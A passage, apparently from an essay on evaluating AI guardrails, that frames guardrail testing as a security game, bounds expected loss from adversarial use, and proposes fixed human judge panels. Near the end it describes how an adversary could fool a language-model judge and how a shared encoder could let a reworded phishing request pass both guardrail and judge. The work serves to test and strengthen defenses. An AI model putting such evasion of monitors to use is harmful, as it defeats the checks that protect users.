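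A threshold on embedding distance always returns an answer, so it cannot exactly match an undecidable policy. Because the same is true of every other guardrail, the theorem is no reason to prefer one metric to another.

Low average error doesn't limit the losses from attacks either. Amer and colleagues show that if a share α of uses is adversarial, each attack succeeds with probability σ, and each successful attack causes a loss of at least λ, then the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. With one adversarial use in 10,000, a 5% success rate and a loss of $100,000, the expected loss is at least 50 cents per use, or $500,000 over a million uses. The formula doesn't include the average error on ordinary traffic, but it does include σ, which the guardrail game measures.

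### Harm without a formal definition

In the encryption game, everyone can agree on whether the adversary guessed correctly. The guardrail game has no such agreed test, because reasonable people disagree about whether a particular response is harmful. This is a serious objection to the guardrail game, since a precise limit on winning means little without an agreed definition of a win.

A fixed judge largely solves this problem. Before testing starts, the developer could name a panel of three people, publish the panel's instructions and agree to accept a majority vote. The claim is then about what this panel would find, and another team can test it. Critics who think the panel is too lenient can give the same responses to a different one and report how the result changes. Similarly, Amer and colleagues recommend that policy writers state a tolerated error rate, for a stated pattern of use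 and against a stated adversary, when exact enforcement is impossible.

The judge can also be much better than the guardrail at recognising harm. A guardrail has a fraction of a second to decide, and an embedding-based one may see only the prompt. A panel can spend an hour on the model's full response, look things up or ask a chemist.

The standard security game for encryption requires both messages to have the same length, so a scheme that meets the definition can still reveal how long a message is. An eavesdropper may be able to guess which web page someone is reading from the amount of data sent. Because the rule about length is explicit, people can see this omission and deal with it separately.

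The judge's errors still affect the result. Suppose an attack gets 1,000 responses past a guardrail, 10 of them are harmful, and the judge wrongly marks 2% of the harmless ones as harmful. The judge would then report about 30 wins, of which about 20 would be mistakes. A second review of the reported wins would correct many of these mistakes. Finding harmful responses that the judge missed takes more work, because reviewers also have to check a sample of the other 970.

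If the judge is a language model, the adversary may learn to fool it and win with text that is useless to a real attacker. The judge also shouldn't share an encoder with the guardrail. If that encoder places a reworded phishing request among ordinary customer questions, the guardrail will accept the request and the judge will mark it harmless.
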